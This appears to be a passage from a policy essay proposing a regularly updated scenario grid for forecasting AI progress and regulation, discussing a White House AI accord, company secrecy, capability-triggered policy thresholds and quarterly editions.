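President Trump and six AI companies have signed the White House Accord (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies promise internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee all of this. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement names no common auditor and no single method of testing. Companies could therefore satisfy it with anything from a demanding investigation to a brief review by a consultant sympathetic to the company.

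The forecaster can model both readings and publish the range. The IEA also had to interpret countries' net-zero pledges. If a promise could add anything from zero to four months, publishing that range at least shows readers how vague the promise is. A company that objects to the lower figure can say more exactly what it will do.

Secrecy is a harder problem because it affects the columns as well as the rows. The best public evidence on the pace of progress inside a frontier company is METR's report on Anthropic, published in November 2026. Four researchers spent 11 weeks there and estimated that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. But Anthropic redacted the most important evidence for competitive reasons, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), and evaluators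 still depend on companies for access. Without that evidence, forecasters have trouble telling which column the world is in.

The grid partly gets around this problem, since its author can fill in all three columns without knowing which one is right. But it doesn't help with estimating the size of the policy effects, which also depend on how the companies work. Some of the missing information is starting to come out. OpenAI and Anthropic have published their loss curves, and McCandlish, who thought the public's need to know had come to outweigh the competitive harm, disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below the legal compute threshold. From 2027, New York will also collect regular summaries of large developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. A state agency could use those summaries to build a better scenario set than any outsider could. For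 now, the ranges have to be wide, and this objection has the least satisfying reply.

### When policy reacts to progress

A fixed row also seems unrealistic because a lot of AI policy depends on what AI can do. *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) describes how companies set conditional red lines that require them to increase security if a model reaches a certain capability. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) proposes something similar for governments, which would set thresholds for when automated AI research becomes dangerous. If AI passed one, companies would get incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading existing AI.

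Written rules of this kind fit the grid quite easily, because the rule stays the same even when its effects differ. Suppose a law requires companies to move a third of their compute to safety work once AI does half of their research. Suppose also that AI reaches that level in month 30 with slow progress, month 10 with middling progress and month 3 with fast progress. The modeller applies the same law in all three cells, starting in a different month in each.

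Some government reactions aren't written into any policy in advance. If AI suddenly began to improve much faster, alarmed governments might pass emergency laws within weeks, so the cell that combines fast progress with enacted laws alone might describe a world that couldn't last. Climate modellers leave a cell empty when their models cannot reach it. An AI forecaster should be slower to do that, because the cell shows what would happen if governments failed to react, and legislators need to know that before deciding whether to act. It would help to add a separate case for likely emergency measures, as the IEA did for the Hormuz crisis.

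### A baseline that lasts only months

An annual report on AI modelled on the *World Energy Outlook* would be out of date for much of each year. A scenario set with a cut-off in June 2026 would have shown the EU's main high-risk duties starting that August, but amendments delayed them by 16 months soon afterwards. By the end of January 2027, new laws in New York and Illinois will have taken effect, and Anthropic's delay may be over.

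An AI scenario set would need to come out about every three months. The work would be manageable because the frontier AI measures that matter for a given outcome might fit on a few pages. The publisher should keep every old edition available and list what changed between editions, separating new laws from new evidence about the pace of progress. Otherwise, if a company quietly dropped a promise, readers would see only that the forecast had changed. In a March 2027 edition, the analyst could record whether New York's largest developers had registered, whether Anthropic said it had resumed training, and whether the 14-day wait was observed for the first new model it covered.
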